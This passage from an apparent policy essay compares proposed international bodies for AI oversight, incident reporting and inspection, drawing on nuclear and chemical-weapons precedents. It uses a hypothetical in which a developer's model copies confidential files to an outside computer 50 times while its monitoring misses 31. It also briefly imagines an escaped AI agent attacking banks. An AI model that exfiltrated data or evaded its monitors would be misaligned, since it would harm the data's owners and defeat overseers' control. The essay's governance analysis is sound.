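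The proposal also divides discussions by level of risk. Experts would handle routine problems, while senior government leaders might take over the most sensitive ones. This could speed up decisions in a crisis, but it would also give the most alarming findings to the people with the strongest political reasons to keep them quiet. The published joint tests are a more promising source of public warnings.

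Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh are cautious about naming governments. They criticise "some countries" for export controls and "technological blockades", which plainly includes the United States, but they name China when they recommend its rules on labelling AI-generated content. A network that worked by consensus might end up writing the same way.

The same programme's next report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), comes closer to the IMF's country reviews. It used public information to assess how well 24 countries, including the United States and China, were prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It covered 130 detailed indicators, such as whether a country had a channel for reporting incidents and whether its reporting rules covered near misses. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents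 and near misses.

The summary does not identify those countries, and the assessment states that it is not "a judgment or ranking" of anyone. An Article IV report, despite its faults, is about one named country. The assessment also measures preparation, so a country with excellent laws could score well while its developers took serious risks. Staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the study, which covers rules that apply to their employers, though independent researchers also contributed.

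The IMF already scores countries on how ready they are to use AI. UNESCO also assesses countries' readiness, generally with the cooperation of the government concerned. In an AI equivalent of an Article IV consultation, a monitoring body would instead question a country's regulators and developers every few months and publish what could go wrong there. Trager's organisation would be fairly close to this if its auditors published their full reports along with the certificates.

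### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals.

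The G20 is attractive because both the United States and China belong to it, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the text. The plan announced on 30 November 2026 does not mention an inspectorate. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered companies and other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, which companies can decline. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

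The compact's wording on incident reporting could matter most. If developers had to report only to their home governments, other countries would still depend on what the US or Chinese government chose to pass on. A better compact would send each report to every member by a deadline. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed 72 hours (Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report*, 2026), far less time than Australia waited to hear of the Medicare breach.

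Britain could also show that it is willing to criticise its own industry. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the British institute published a finding about DeepMind as bluntly as it did about Anthropic, other governments would have more reason to trust its tests.

### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China may also warn each other directly. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed a system for reporting dangerous AI incidents with Chinese officials ahead of talks at the White House, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Axios later reported that the American government had announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. But on 3 October Bessent still described the notification process as a proposal that he assumed China would accept (The News International's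 *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, 2026).

Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, has called for AI crisis hotlines with China and asked developers in both countries to let independent testers examine their models before release (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

A hotline could prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese banks, an early call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. Officials could also use the call to share technical details that would be dangerous to publish. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

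A message between two governments is also not a candid warning, because no one else is told. Both governments might prefer this, since each could learn about the other's accidents without publicly admitting its own. They could reduce the problem by agreeing to pass every notice to an international body within, say, a week.

### One finding in three bodies

Suppose that Halden, an imaginary developer, is using a new, unreleased model internally. Halden's home state helped found the international body and pays a quarter of its budget. Halden says its monitoring catches 95% of forbidden actions. Evaluators give the model ordinary tasks in which it has a chance to copy confidential files to an outside computer. It does so 50 times, and the monitoring catches 19 of these and misses 31.

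Inspectors from the International AI Agency could run this test themselves if the model was above the computing threshold and the home state did not claim a national security exemption. They would probably record the result clearly. Halden would then object that publication could teach criminals how to evade monitoring. That is a fair reason to withhold the method, but not the figure of 31 out of 50. If the agency gave in, partner governments would get a confidential report, and companies in other countries would keep buying Halden's products without knowing about the problem.

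The International AI Organisation would not test the model. Its auditors could learn of the problem only if Halden's national regulator had run the test and they happened to read the file. If they picked 20 of the regulator's 200 files at random, they would have a one in ten chance of picking that one. Even then, their report would be about the regulator. It might sensibly recommend that the regulator "follow up more promptly when monitoring fails", but nobody would recognise that as a warning about Halden.

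One institute in the network might test the model under an agreement with Halden. Its staff could easily state the result, because technical reports are full of such numbers. But Halden could block publication if the agreement gave it a veto. The institute's own government might also ask for a delay, particularly if it was negotiating with Halden's home state about trade. The institute could compromise by publishing the result for an unnamed "Model B", which would help researchers but not Halden's customers.

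| Link | International AI Agency | International AI Organisation | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | Likely, unless the home state claims an exemption | **Most likely to stop here**, since auditors may never read the file | Likely, if Halden agrees to the test |
| Stated | Clearly | As a criticism of the regulator | Clearly, in a technical report |
| Published | **Most likely to stop here**, with only partner governments informed | Probably, without Halden's name | **Most likely to stop here**, if Halden or a government objects |
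| Heard | Widely, if the agency names Halden | Readers see a valid certificate and feel reassured | Specialists notice, but ministers may not |

The finding could go unreported even if nobody lied or made a threat. The agency would be honouring a reasonable request for secrecy, the organisation would be doing the audit it promised, and the institute would be keeping to its contract. The certificate is the worst outcome because it would give false reassurance, as Britain's financial assessment did in 2006.

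The body therefore needs to settle the terms of publication before anyone runs the test. In January, Halden might agree to let the body publish Halden's name and the main result after 60 days, because it expects to pass. If the body asked only in March, when Halden knew it had failed, Halden would have a strong reason to refuse.

### Would powerful states admit inspectors?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the strongest evidence against critics who doubt that the United States or China would ever let in an international inspectorate. Both countries belong to it, as does Russia, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit chemical plants in all three, although these are private businesses with valuable secrets. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, is among those now asking governments to treat AI as they have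 treated earlier global dangers. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed such risks before.

The convention's record on surprise inspections is less encouraging. It lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. But an American law of 1998 lets the president refuse on national security grounds, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Powerful states have accepted inspectors at the sites they declare, but kept a way to refuse inspections elsewhere.

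Powerful members have also punished the head of an inspection body. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's director, José Bustani, who was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Membership would have brought inspectors into Iraq while the United States was making its case for war. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not get his job back.

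Belfield expects inspections to expand gradually, as they did for nuclear power. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Gradual growth makes it easier for governments to join. But Belfield accepts that building these institutions could take decades, and AI is changing much faster than nuclear reactors did.

Governments may also disagree about whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify inspections. Belfield answers that independent tests would produce the evidence to settle the question, which is a good argument for testing first. The appeals of autumn 2026 suggest that concern is already widespread. A shock can make governments more ambitious for a while. One study in Hatz's review found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals for international control of nuclear technology that would normally have seemed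 naive.

The United States has so far chosen a different approach. In September 2026, technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Would inspectors leak secrets?

A serious objection is that an inspector who can examine a frontier model could also steal it, or be hacked by someone who wants to. Another study that Hatz reviews describes how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, despite its extreme security. Copying a model's weights would be easier than copying a bomb.

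But developers already have several security weaknesses, and inspectors would add one more. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Tests run on the developer's own computers would expose few secrets, and puzzles for chips to solve would expose even fewer.

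With the most private methods, inspectors can answer only the easiest questions, such as how much computing power a company used. To learn why Halden's monitoring missed 31 actions, they would have to read the model's logs, the monitor's settings and perhaps the code. Hatz also describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked revealing something sensitive. An AI body could begin with tests that expose little and ask for deeper access as it earned trust, but its early warnings would be less specific.

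### A body without the United States or China

A body that lacked one of the two leading countries would have serious gaps, but it could still have covered 67% of the notable models of 2025 without China, or 45% without the United States. It could also have tested any open-weight models from the missing country.

Membership would affect the body's reputation as well as its coverage. China would treat a group of American allies as a tool of American policy, even if its tests were fair. Hatz notes a similar criticism that proposed clubs of advanced countries could deepen the division between countries that have the technology and those that do not. A group of middle powers would avoid the charge of serving American policy, but it would have less expertise.

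Such a group could still have influence as a market. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models sold in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. American companies have to comply if they want European customers, whether or not the US government approves. But these rules may not cover models that a company uses only internally, which is where the Halden problem arose.

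The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is a precedent for monitoring without the full commitment of the strongest states. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and it has never entered into force. Its monitoring stations operate anyway, and they detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. They didn't need North Korea's permission, because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries. AI inspectors will seldom be able to gather evidence without the permission of the country they are monitoring.

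An international body could start work sooner with companies' consent than under a treaty. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have let METR assess them, so the body could ask for the same access under its own publication rules. A developer might agree because a good report from a trusted outsider would help it win customers. But the companies with the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to stay away, and the others could leave after their first bad report.

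Governments in a smaller group could make leaving more expensive. They buy a lot of software for hospitals, tax offices and armies, and could agree to buy frontier AI only from developers that admit the body's testers and accept its publication rules. If 21 governments and the European Commission did this together, Halden would have to weigh one embarrassing report against losing its contracts with all of them.
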